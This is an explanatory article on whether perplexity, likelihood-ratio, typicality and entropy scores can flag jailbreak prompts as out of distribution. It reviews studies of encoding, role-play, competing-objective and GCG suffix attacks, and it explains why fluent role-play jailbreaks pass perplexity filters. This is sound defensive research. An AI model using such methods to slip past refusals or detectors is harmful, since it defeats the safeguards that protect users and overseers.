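# Can Uncertainty Estimates Flag Jailbreak Prompts as Out of Distribution?

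## What does it mean to call a jailbreak prompt out of distribution?

A large language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, which is called pretraining. They then train it to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. Teaching it to refuse is called safety training.

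A jailbreak prompt is designed to make a model answer a request that its safety training taught it to refuse. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to vandalise a road sign, but answers when the user puts the same question inside a short story. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes this as a failure of invariance, because the model's behaviour changes with the surface of the prompt even though the harmful intent stays the same. The original question is a plain harmful request, because it uses no technique for getting round refusal.

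One common defence is a guard model, a separate classifier trained to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. A guard model trained on examples of attacks may miss new kinds, which keep appearing, so *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) calls for detectors that generalise to unseen attacks. Some researchers have therefore tried to do without attack examples. They compute one number per prompt, measuring how unfamiliar the prompt is or how uncertain the model is when processing it, and flag the prompt if that number crosses a threshold. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) states that the goal is for all jailbreak prompts to fall on one side of the threshold and all benign ones on the other.

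Such detectors rest on the hypothesis that jailbreaks work where safety training did not reach, so jailbreak prompts should look unfamiliar to the model. Jeong et al. (2025), in *Playing the Fool*, offer some direct support. They found that moving harmful inputs away from the safety-training data raises both the model's uncertainty and the attack's chance of success. *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy* (Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues, 2026) starts from a related idea. A model should be fairly certain how to treat a harmless question, and safety training should make it fairly certain how to treat an openly harmful request. A jailbreak prompt fits neither pattern, so uncertainty should rise. But the paper's explanation is that such prompts lead to sequences of tokens with little precedent in the *pretraining* data. This is a different body of text from the safety-training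 data, so a prompt that is unfamiliar relative to one may be normal relative to the other.

### Unfamiliar compared with what?

Out of distribution (OOD) means unlikely to have come from a stated reference distribution. Whether something is OOD therefore depends on the reference chosen. For example, a 30 °C afternoon is ordinary compared with Singapore's weather records but far out of distribution compared with Oslo's January records. In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal complain that researchers use the term ambiguously, and that people may think they have made progress on OOD data in general when they have made progress on only one kind of shift.

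Outliers can also be mistaken for OOD inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguish OOD inputs from outliers, which differ considerably from other data points but may still come from the same distribution. For example, a user who asks an assistant to scan a line of medieval Welsh verse has sent an outlier without attempting an attack.

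For jailbreak prompts, at least four distributions could serve as the reference:

- pretraining text, meaning the books, web pages, code and forum threads from which the model learned language;
- safety-training prompts, the much smaller collection on which developers taught the model when to refuse;
- a service's normal traffic, meaning whatever its users actually send;
- a detector's own reference set, the sample of prompts that the detector treats as normal.

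A jailbreak prompt might be written in fluent English as a scene between two invented characters, with a profession and a way of talking for one of them and a harmful request in the dialogue. This prompt would not be unusual relative to pretraining text, because its wording is ordinary and novels, screenplays and forum games contain many such scenes.

The same text may be rare among safety-training prompts if the developers collected mostly direct questions. This varies by model, and outsiders can seldom check. There is evidence that Anthropic trained its 2023 model Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play. If so, role-play attacks resembled prompts from that model's safety training.

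If we compare our role-play prompt with normal traffic instead, whether it is out of distribution depends on the service. *State of AI* (2026) examined usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many companies' models, and found that role-play made up about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models handled there. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, sorted ChatGPT messages by topic, and United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* puts games and role-play at 0.4% of messages. The comparison is rough because one figure counts tokens and the other counts messages, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

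The detector's reference set is the distribution an engineer can choose. If the engineer fills it with short factual questions, the role-play prompt will stand out, but so will every harmless story. If the engineer samples it from a role-play service, the prompt may look typical. For measures with no explicit reference set, the training data of the model that supplies the score serves as an implicit one.

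### Why jailbreaks work

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the usual account of why safety training fails. It proposes two causes, mismatched generalization and competing objectives, and papers from 2026 still sort attacks this way. Only mismatched generalization predicts that jailbreak prompts will be unfamiliar.

Mismatched generalization arises because pretraining covers far more than safety training, so the model has abilities in areas where it was never taught to refuse. Wei and colleagues rewrote harmful requests in a standard text encoding that GPT-4 (OpenAI's leading model at the time) could read. On a set of 32 harmful requests, GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 34% of the encoded versions and Claude v1.3 to 38%, compared with 3% and 0% without any attack. The researchers think it plausible that refusal failed because the input was far outside the safety-training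 distribution, which is the most direct form of the out-of-distribution hypothesis.

The same experiment also shows that such an attack can't be so strange that the model fails to understand it. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo gave on-topic answers to only 3% of the encoded requests, and 91% of its outcomes were unclear, largely because it could not make sense of the encoding. With a simple letter-substitution cipher instead, 62% of GPT-4's outcomes and 91% of Claude's were unclear. An attacker who relies on mismatched generalization needs a prompt that safety training missed but that the model can still follow, which favors prompts closer to what pretraining covered. A working attack of this type should therefore be far from the safety-training prompts, but it need not be especially far from pretraining text.

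Some jailbreaks instead exploit competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. The attacker adds harmless-looking instructions about the form of the answer, chosen so that a refusal would break them. The input doesn't have to be strange to create this conflict.

Two control experiments in *Jailbroken*, run for another purpose, suggest that a jailbreak's success doesn't depend only on how peculiar its text is. An instruction about how the answer should open led GPT-4 to answer 22% of the harmful requests. Replacing the prescribed opening with a neutral greeting lowered the figure to 6%. A list of rules about the answer's wording worked on 25% of requests, and the same list with the rules inverted worked on none. The two prompts in each pair look about equally peculiar, yet one gets past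 refusal far more often. The samples are small, however: 22% against 6% is seven requests against two.

The two causes are hard to separate cleanly. The role-play attack that worked best on GPT-4, which Wei and colleagues describe as a competing-objectives attack, succeeded on 75% of the requests there and on none with Claude v1.3. If Anthropic's training on harmful role-play explains the difference, then coverage matters for competing objectives as well, which gives the hypothesis back some support. That training may also explain why Claude refused a harmless control question posed as role-play. The strongest single attack combined both causes and succeeded on 94% of requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends this point with the hypothesis that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together, because the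 combination falls outside what safety training covered.

None of this is settled. Wei and colleagues had no access to the training data of the models they attacked, and describe their confirmation as indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and says the specific reasons for failure are still not understood well enough.

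A more abstract argument suggests that every jailbreak must be new in *some* respect. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes a condition that holds throughout training but stops holding once people use the model. Training examples of safe behaviour fit the rule "be safe" and the rule "be safe while the condition holds, and dangerous otherwise" equally well, so no amount of such data can distinguish the two. On this view, most jailbreak techniques exploit such a condition. This gives the hypothesis some support, but the condition could be anything, and nearly every prompt is new in many respects that do not matter. A detector has to measure novelty in the respect that matters without having seen an attack that would reveal it.

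### Two kinds of uncertainty

Many detectors measure a model's uncertainty about its predictions and treat it as a sign that a prompt is unfamiliar relative to a reference distribution. Uncertainty and unfamiliarity are different properties, so it helps to know which kind of uncertainty a detector is meant to measure.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real variety in the possible answers, so more data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, and more data of the right kind would reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with two questions: whether a fair coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Somebody who knows no Swahili might answer fifty-fifty to both, but a dictionary would remove only the uncertainty about the word, which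 is epistemic.

Language models have both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A request for the opening line of a poem has thousands of good answers, so a model should spread its probability widely. That spread is aleatoric and doesn't indicate an attack. Jailbreak detection would rely on epistemic uncertainty, which should rise where training data was sparse. A formula can split a model's total uncertainty into the two parts, but it requires several models or several plausible settings of one model's parameters.

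The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is disputed. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that a person who knew a coin's exact physical state could predict the toss better than chance, so uncertainty that had seemed aleatoric would become epistemic. The distinction therefore makes sense only relative to a chosen model of the situation, much as OOD makes sense only relative to a chosen reference.

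*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) offers a harsher criticism, finding that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" each for several different mathematical quantities, which generally disagree. It lists several misleading ideas in the literature, including the claim that epistemic uncertainty increases for examples outside the training data while aleatoric uncertainty does not. This is a problem for the jailbreak hypothesis, which relies on the first half of that claim.

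Li and colleagues show how uncertainty can fail to identify out-of-distribution inputs. An image classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane a dog if the picture contains the features it uses to tell dogs from cats. Its uncertainty reflects how hard it is to choose between the two labels, not whether the picture belongs with the training data. The reverse error also occurs, when a normal picture is ambiguous and uncertainty is high. Li and colleagues studied image classifiers, so their results do not automatically carry over to models that write text. But a jailbroken model could easily make a similar error and produce a harmful answer with complete confidence.

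### Unusual is not the same as harmful

Even a perfect measure of unfamiliarity would not measure harm. In the table below, the reference is the normal traffic of a service used mostly for role-play.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Two invented characters argue in a tavern | A fluent role-play prompt with a harmful request in the dialogue |
| Unusual | A request for a soup recipe, written in a text encoding | A harmful request, written in the same encoding |

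An OOD detector can separate the rows, typical and unusual prompts, but not the columns, harmless and harmful ones. It will pass the tavern scene and flag the encoded harmful request, so a test that includes only those two cells will make it look excellent. But it will also pass the role-play attack, which resembles what other users of the service write, and flag the soup recipe. Changing the reference distribution moves prompts between rows but doesn't help the detector separate the columns. A plain harmful request might be rare in a service's traffic, but it is among the most ordinary prompts in a safety-training set.

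A version of this problem also arises in training. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes the WildJailbreak dataset, which crosses plain and adversarial wording with harmful and harmless content. The dataset includes harmless prompts rewritten with the same jailbreak tactics as the harmful ones, because a model trained only on harmful examples of those tactics might learn to refuse harmless prompts as well. A detector should be tested on such prompts too. The difficulty also extends beyond text. *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) compared OOD detectors on agents trained by reinforcement learning and found it hard in practice to tell harmless OOD events from potentially unsafe ones.

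### Attempts and successes

"Harmful" in that table describes only what the user is asking for. A harmful prompt is any prompt that seeks harmful content, including plain requests. An attack attempt is a harmful prompt that also uses a technique to get around refusal, and a successful attack is an attempt that the model answers.

Wei and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful if the attacker modifies a request that the model should refuse and the model gives an on-topic response to the original request. They classify other responses as refusals or unclear. They do not grade the answers for accuracy or usefulness, so a successful jailbreak might be of little practical help to a criminal.

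The distinction matters for detection because success depends on the model as well as the prompt. The role-play attack described above usually worked on GPT-4 but never on Claude v1.3. A score computed from the text alone must be the same in both cases, but one computed from the target model's behaviour could differ, and might in principle distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. Rubenbauer and colleagues note that models refuse some adversarial prompts just as they refuse plain harmful ones, so they concentrate on the adversarial prompts that the model answers. Their detection rate is therefore not comparable with that of a study that counts every attempt.

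### Scoring a detector

Two numbers come up often in this field. The ten prompts below, with invented scores, show how they work. A higher score means a more unfamiliar prompt.

| Score | 95 | 90 | 85 | 80 | 70 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | attack | attack | normal | attack | attack | normal | normal | attack | normal | normal |

AUROC is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random normal prompt. It is also the area under the curve that plots the share of attacks caught against the share of normal prompts flagged as the threshold moves. Five attacks and five normal prompts make 25 pairs. The attacks at 95 and 90 score higher than all five normal prompts, those at 80 and 70 score higher than four each, and the one at 30 scores higher than two. The attack therefore scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC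 of 0.80. Guessing would give 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means that attacks tend to score *lower* than normal prompts. One could then flag low scores instead, but only after seeing enough attacks to know that they tend to score lower.

FPR@95 is the share of normal prompts flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of attacks. Catching four of the five attacks here would be only 80%, so the detector has to catch all five, which means lowering the threshold to 30. It then also flags three of the five normal prompts, those scoring 85, 50 and 40, so the FPR@95 is 60%.

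So a detector can have a respectable AUROC and still flag most normal prompts. The high false positive rate here comes almost entirely from the attack at 30, which might be our fluent role-play prompt. Without it, AUROC rises to 0.90 and FPR@95 falls to 20%. Both numbers depend heavily on which attacks and normal prompts a study includes, and neither reflects how rare attacks are in real traffic.

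## Does a prompt's low probability give it away?

The simplest measure of a prompt's unfamiliarity uses probabilities that a language model already computes. Given the start of a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so we can run a prompt through it and record how probable each token was. The model would rarely produce a prompt full of improbable tokens, and perhaps ordinary users would rarely write one.

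Perplexity turns these probabilities into a single number:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens) )

Here n is the number of tokens, and the sum runs over all of them. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 10 means the text was as hard to predict, on average, as draws from ten equally likely tokens. A perplexity filter flags any prompt that scores above a threshold. Its implicit reference distribution is the scoring model's training text.

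### Dilution and windows

Suppose a prompt has 20 ordinary tokens, and the model gives each a probability of 0.1. Its perplexity is 10. An attacker then adds 20 tokens of gibberish, each with a probability of 0.0001. The average negative log probability (base 10) is now (20 × 1 + 20 × 4) / 40 = 2.5, so the perplexity is 10^2.5, or about 316, and a filter with a threshold of 100 would block the prompt. If the attacker adds another 160 ordinary tokens, the average falls to (180 × 1 + 20 × 4) / 200 = 1.3 and the perplexity falls to about 20. The same filter would then let the prompt through with the gibberish still in it.

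To keep ordinary text from masking improbable tokens, the filter splits the prompt into short windows, computes the perplexity of each, and flags the prompt if any window exceeds the threshold. A run of 20 improbable tokens always fills at least one ten-token window, and that window has a perplexity of 10,000 however much ordinary text surrounds it.

| Prompt | Perplexity of the whole | Highest ten-token window |
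|---|---|---|
| 20 ordinary tokens | 10 | 10 |
| The same, plus 20 tokens of gibberish | 316 | 10,000 |
| The same, plus 160 more ordinary tokens | 20 | 10,000 |

Checking a prompt in windows can raise more false alarms, because a short stretch has less ordinary text to offset an unusual surname or web address, and a long prompt has many windows, each of which could trigger a false alarm. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* looks for individual suspicious tokens instead, taking their context into account.

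*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives a harmless example of how much one token can affect the perplexity of a short text. Under GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, "This film is good" has a perplexity of about 137. Changing "good" to "bad" reverses the meaning and raises the perplexity to about 237. Misspelling "good" as "goodd" raises it to about 1,045.

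### Filters against machine-made attacks

Interest in perplexity filters grew in 2023, after researchers published the algorithm GCG (greedy coordinate gradient). It searches for a string of tokens that, added to the end of a harmful request, stops a model from refusing. The strings usually look like gibberish, so perplexity filters were an obvious defense to try.

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GCG to produce 1,407 prompts and measured their perplexity with GPT-2. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. The researchers did not count the prompts that still contained the algorithm's starting string as real attacks. All the other prompts had a perplexity above 200.

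They compared these prompts with about 175,000 ordinary ones from seven datasets. Ordinary prompts in proper English generally scored low, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. These high-scoring prompts tended to be single words or short phrases, especially ones containing code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. A threshold of 1,000 would therefore catch most GCG attacks but also flag many harmless prompts, including some with only a typing error.

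To reduce these false alarms, Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on perplexity and length together. GCG prompts are fairly long, because each contains a complete request and a suffix, whereas many ordinary prompts with huge perplexities were very short. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 machine-made attacks in the test set. But they trained it on half of all the attack prompts, so it lacks the main advantage of this kind of detector, which is needing no examples of attacks.

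It also missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test set. These came from a collection of 79 prompts written to get past GPT-4's refusals, and their perplexities resembled those of ordinary text.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested plain and windowed perplexity filters on five open-weight chat models. Both filters caught nearly every GCG attack, but these attacks were not optimized to keep perplexity low.

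Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of plain harmful requests, so all of those requests passed by design. In effect, the filter's standard for a normal prompt was a harmful request in tidy English. Yet it flagged some harmless prompts. On everyday instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark, the plain filter flagged 6% on average and the windowed filter 9%, with the windowed filter reaching 16% for one model, Guanaco. The researchers considered it untenable to drop one harmless query in ten, and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences instead of discarding them.

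The results also varied with the scoring model. The plain filter flagged 11% of harmless prompts with Vicuna and 3% with Falcon. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) makes the general objection that perplexities from different language models are not comparable. A threshold chosen for one model is therefore of little use for another.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports the same pattern in Google's models for a related problem, malicious instructions hidden in an email that the model retrieves. A perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable strings and poorly against one that produced readable text.

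### Attacks in fluent language

Alon and Kamfonas tested only 23 human-written prompts, which date from 2023. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) examined six defences that inspect or alter a prompt before the model answers, including a perplexity filter. They collected a larger sample of 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, mostly from more than 40 public sources such as Reddit and GitHub, and ran them on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters.

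Before looking at the results, Pratap and colleagues predicted that if the filter's assumption were false, attacks would overlap with ordinary prompts in perplexity or even score lower, and the filter would flag almost nothing at any threshold. The results matched this prediction. Testing 100 prompts on six models at five thresholds gave 3,000 records, and the filter flagged none of them. An automated judge rated the jailbreak successful in 346 of those records. The researchers call the boundary inverted because the attacks' perplexities were at or below the range of ordinary prompts, and below the ordinary average. Their case study gives no perplexity figures for either group, so the size of the gap is unknown.

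Zero out of 3,000 is weaker evidence than it sounds because there were only 100 different prompts. A filter that could catch 3% of such prompts would still miss 100 in a row about one time in twenty. The researchers also define the attacks they study partly by their ordinary perplexity, so a perplexity filter was bound to do badly. The audit also shows that such prompts are easy to find in public and that some of them still work on recent models. The researchers assumed attackers who do not know which defence is in place and do not adapt to it, so the prompts got past the filter without being designed to.

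The jailbreaks succeeded 13.3% of the time on average without any defence and 11.5% of the time with the perplexity filter. A filter that flags nothing can't have caused that drop. The paper mentions 803 records that "get filtered through the token-ratio heuristic" but does not explain how they fit with a count of zero detections. Variation between runs may account for some of the difference in success rates, since success against one model, Gemma 4, rose from 0% to 5% with the filter in place.

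Still, the main result is unsurprising, because perplexity mostly measures how unusual a text is relative to pretraining data. A role-play jailbreak can therefore be easy to predict word by word even if safety training included nothing like it.

Pratap and colleagues argue that flagging low perplexity instead would not work, because no threshold would restore detection without discarding most ordinary traffic. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) found a similar reversal in retrieval, where planted malicious documents had lower perplexity than legitimate ones, and warned that such a filter would penalise the most reliable legitimate passages.

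Like human authors, automated attacks can produce fluent text. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) point out in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* that these attacks can add fluent-looking suffixes and still match the whole-prompt perplexity of ordinary prompts. A windowed score may still spike, but an isolated spike is not enough to identify such a suffix.

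### When unfamiliar data is more likely

Research on images gives some reason to doubt that a better model of ordinary prompts would solve these problems. This research usually uses likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to an input, or the probability density if the data are continuous. For texts of equal length, a higher likelihood means a lower perplexity.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained generative models on one set of images and then used them to score a different set. A generative model learns the distribution of its training data and can produce new examples from it. One would expect it to give foreign images a lower likelihood than images of the kind it was trained on. With a model called Glow, the researchers found the opposite:

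| Training images | Score on test images of the same kind | Score on foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN, house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |

The scores are in bits per dimension, and a lower score means a higher likelihood. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), so a gap of about 1.08 bits per dimension adds up to roughly 3,300 bits per image. A filter that flagged unlikely images would flag CIFAR-10's dogs and trucks before it flagged the images of house numbers.

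The same thing happened with two other kinds of generative model. One of them, PixelCNN, predicts an image pixel by pixel, much as a language model predicts text token by token. But when a Glow model is trained on house numbers instead, it does not give CIFAR-10 images the higher likelihood.

One explanation is that likelihood depends heavily on low-level features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that normalizing flows, the family of models that includes Glow, learn local correlations between pixels. The pixels of a smooth image are easy to predict from their neighbours, whatever the image shows.

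Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found a similar problem in data that look more like text. They trained a model on DNA sequences from known classes of bacteria, written in the letters A, C, G and T, and tested whether likelihood could pick out sequences from classes missing from the training data. The AUROC was only 0.626. Likelihood depended strongly on the share of letters that were G or C, which varies widely among bacteria, so a sequence from an unfamiliar class could get a high likelihood just because it had a high share of those letters.

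The same may well be true of prompts. Spelling, grammar, formatting and choice of language all affect perplexity, and an attacker can get them right without changing what the prompt asks for.

### The typical set

Likelihood has a further problem even when the distribution is known perfectly, because the most likely inputs can be ones that almost never occur.

A Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) in 1,024 dimensions, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in each, is densest at the centre. A sample's squared distance from the centre is the sum of its 1,024 squared coordinates, which average 1 each, so a typical sample lies at a distance of about √1,024 = 32. Nearly all samples lie at distances between 30 and 34, and practically none are near the densest point.

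This happens because there is little volume near the centre. The density at a distance of 16 is about 10^167 times higher than at 32, but a thin shell at 16 has about 10^308 times less volume than an equally thin shell at 32, which far outweighs the higher density.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that this explains the odd results with images. Their example is a Gaussian centred on a uniformly grey picture. The grey picture has the highest density, yet samples from the distribution never look like it. Similarly, images of house numbers might lie in a region to which a model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns high density but from which it almost never samples.

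The region that contains nearly all samples is called the typical set. Formally, it consists of inputs whose negative log-likelihood is close to the distribution's entropy, which is the average negative log-likelihood of its samples. A typicality test measures the gap between the two:

gap = | −log p(x) − entropy |

The test flags an input if the gap is too large, so an input can fail for being either too likely or too unlikely.

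The experiments on GCG include a rough counterpart in text. GCG started from a row of repeated exclamation marks, and Alon and Kamfonas found that prompts ending in this string had perplexities below 18. Few users write that way, but a repeated character is easy to predict. A perplexity filter would pass such a prompt, while a typicality test might flag it as too predictable.

Nalisnick and colleagues applied their test to small batches of images. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of two-image batches of house numbers and every ten-image batch. It also flagged about 1% of normal batches. Larger batches are easier to flag correctly because averaging reduces the effect of variation between individual images, but a prompt filter usually has to judge one prompt at a time.

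The typicality test also sometimes failed outright. With a PixelCNN trained on clothing, it flagged only about 1% of batches from NotMNIST, another foreign set, even with 25 images in each batch. The two sets had almost the same distribution of likelihoods, so the test couldn't distinguish them. Fluent jailbreaks pose the same problem, because checking for unusually high or low perplexity won't catch a prompt whose perplexity is ordinary.

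Other researchers have looked for the typical set in other ways. Wang, Dai and colleagues transform inputs so that normal ones become white noise, then flag any that don't (*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, 2020). The jailbreak detector Trust the Typical applies the typical-set idea to a model's internal representations of prompts.

### Likelihood ratios

Ren and colleagues responded to the problem by trying to remove the irrelevant part of the likelihood. They treat an input as a mixture of background and meaningful content. In text, the background would be common words such as "the" and "of", and the content would be the words that carry the meaning. They train one model on normal data and a second, the background model, on the same data with random letters changed. The changes damage the meaningful patterns but leave the general statistics roughly intact.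 The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

score = log p(x under the main model) − log p(x under the background model)

A low score suggests that the input is out of distribution.

Suppose a service answers questions about cooking. If the main model and the background model both give "the" a probability of 0.05, the word doesn't affect the score. If the main model gives "braise" a probability of 0.01 and the background model gives it 0.0001, the word multiplies the ratio by 100. If the probabilities for "mortgage" are 0.00001 and 0.0001, the word divides the ratio by 10. These numbers are invented, but they show how two prompts with equal perplexity can get very different scores.

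The method assumes that both models capture the background equally well. It also requires choosing how many letters to change. Ren and colleagues found that changing 10 to 20% worked well in most of their experiments. They also reported that the ratio detected unfamiliar images much better than raw likelihood did.

### What no detector can guarantee

Likelihood ratios and typicality tests both fix some failures of likelihood. But Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that no detector that scores each input on its own can work against every kind of anomaly, even if it is built with perfect knowledge of the normal distribution. As long as different inputs can share a score, there are always some abnormal distributions on which the detector does no better than guessing. If it flags 5% of normal inputs,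 it will also flag 5% of inputs from those distributions.

To see how the proof works, suppose 1,000 different prompts are equally likely in normal traffic and so have the same likelihood score. A second source of prompts could match normal traffic except that it sends one particular prompt from the 1,000 whenever any of them would have come up. The two sources differ, but their likelihood scores have the same distribution. The same construction works for any other score if we keep how often each value occurs the same and change which inputs produce it.

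The theorem shows that such anomalies exist for every detector, but only experiments can show whether jailbreak prompts are among them. Experiments so far suggest that fluent jailbreaks come close to being such anomalies for detectors based on perplexity.

In practice, a change that helps with one kind of anomaly often hurts with another. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compared several scores for a model trained on FashionMNIST. One of them comes from *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019), which adjusts likelihood for how complex an image is, as measured by a general image compressor. These are some of the AUROC values:

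| Foreign images | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Input complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.165 | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.998 | 0.546 | 0.999 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.508 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.490 |

The likelihood ratio fixes the problem with handwritten digits but detects house numbers little better than chance, whereas raw likelihood detected them almost perfectly. Input complexity works on both but fails on scenes and noise. The paper's own method scored at least 0.887 on all eight out-of-distribution datasets in the comparison. A detector can therefore do well across a whole benchmark, even though there must be some anomaly it would miss.

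Zhang and colleagues also reject the typical set as an explanation for the image results, and think the models are simply wrong. Nobody would expect to draw a house number from the true CIFAR-10 distribution, so its probability there should be zero, and a model that gives it a high likelihood is wrong. But the error can be small. Suppose there are a million equally likely normal images and 10,000 foreign ones that should have zero probability. If a model wrongly spreads 1% of its total probability evenly over the foreign images, each of them gets 1 in a million and each normal image gets 0.99 in a million. Each foreign image is then more likely than any normal one, even though 99% of the images the model generates are normal.

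They add that the typical set is a somewhat arbitrary choice. In a long series of tosses of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, all heads is the most likely sequence, but it is not in the typical set, whose members have close to 75% heads. Replacing one of those members with all heads would give a set of the same size with a slightly higher total probability, so it is hard to see why all heads should count as abnormal. Zhang and colleagues suggest that if typicality tests work, it may be because they happen to correct for the models' errors.

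Their explanation is plausible for images, but it relies on normal and foreign inputs never overlapping, which is doubtful for jailbreaks. A novelist and an attacker could send the same opening to a role-play scene, and jailbreak prompts posted on public forums may end up in the pretraining data of later models. Zhang and colleagues prove that when two distributions overlap, no test can separate them without error. They also show that a more accurate model can then be a *worse* detector. In one experiment, they treated a trained model as the true distribution of normal images, so that they knew it exactly. The true distribution detected photographs of faces with an AUROC of 0.96, while a rough approximation of it reached 0.98. Computing perplexity with a stronger language model might therefore not improve jailbreak detection.

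Anyone who builds a detector has to assume something about the anomalies it should catch. A perplexity filter relies on attacks being hard to predict, which was true of GCG's suffixes but is false of fluent role-play. In a likelihood ratio, the second model represents the assumption, and Zhang and colleagues note that the ratio is the optimal test if that model describes the anomalies correctly. Zhang and Wischik also defend the ratio as a principled method rather than a fix in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*. A suitable second model is hard to find for jailbreaks. One trained on scrambled prompts might represent gibberish suffixes reasonably well, but it would poorly represent a well-written story containing a harmful request. Training it on real jailbreaks would probably work better, but the detector would then depend on examples of attacks, which it was not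 supposed to need.

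## Is the model less sure of its next words during a jailbreak?

A fluent jailbreak prompt can pass a perplexity filter because its wording is ordinary, but the model's answer may still reveal the jailbreak. Several detectors therefore measure how certain the model is about its answer instead of how predictable the prompt is.

Predictive entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

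entropy = − Σ p(token) × ln p(token)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it rises as more tokens become plausible. To see why a jailbreak might raise it, suppose that an answer can begin in only two ways, with a refusal or with an agreement to help:

| Probability of a refusal | Entropy | Typical prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.06 | Plain harmful request |
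| 50% | 0.69 | Jailbreak prompt that partly works |
| 1% | 0.06 | Harmless question |

The middle row illustrates Rubenbauer and colleagues' starting idea, that a jailbreak prompt fits neither of the model's practised responses. But a jailbreak that overcame the refusal completely would belong in the bottom row, with entropy as low as a harmless question's.

### Complicated sentences

An early experiment on this idea comes from Steindl, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Obfuscation Attacks and Large Language Model Uncertainty*. They took three harmful requests that Llama 2, Meta's 2023 chat model, refused. They then used rewritten versions, with convoluted syntax and rarer words, that the model was unlikely to refuse. Their intuition was that each change pushes the prompt further from the distribution that safety training covered. For each version they sampled 25 answers and computed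 the predictive entropy:

| Topic of request | Model size | Plain | Obfuscated | Simplified again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 7B | 164 | 339 | 213 |
| Fake news | 70B | 95 | 261 | 121 |
| Explosives | 7B | 144 | 311 | 182 |
| Explosives | 70B | 90 | 247 | 93 |
| Racist website | 7B | 119 | 390 | 146 |
| Racist website | 70B | 79 | 287 | 132 |

Obfuscation at least doubled the entropy in every case. For the last column, the larger model shortened and simplified the obfuscated prompts, and the entropy fell most of the way back to its level before obfuscation.

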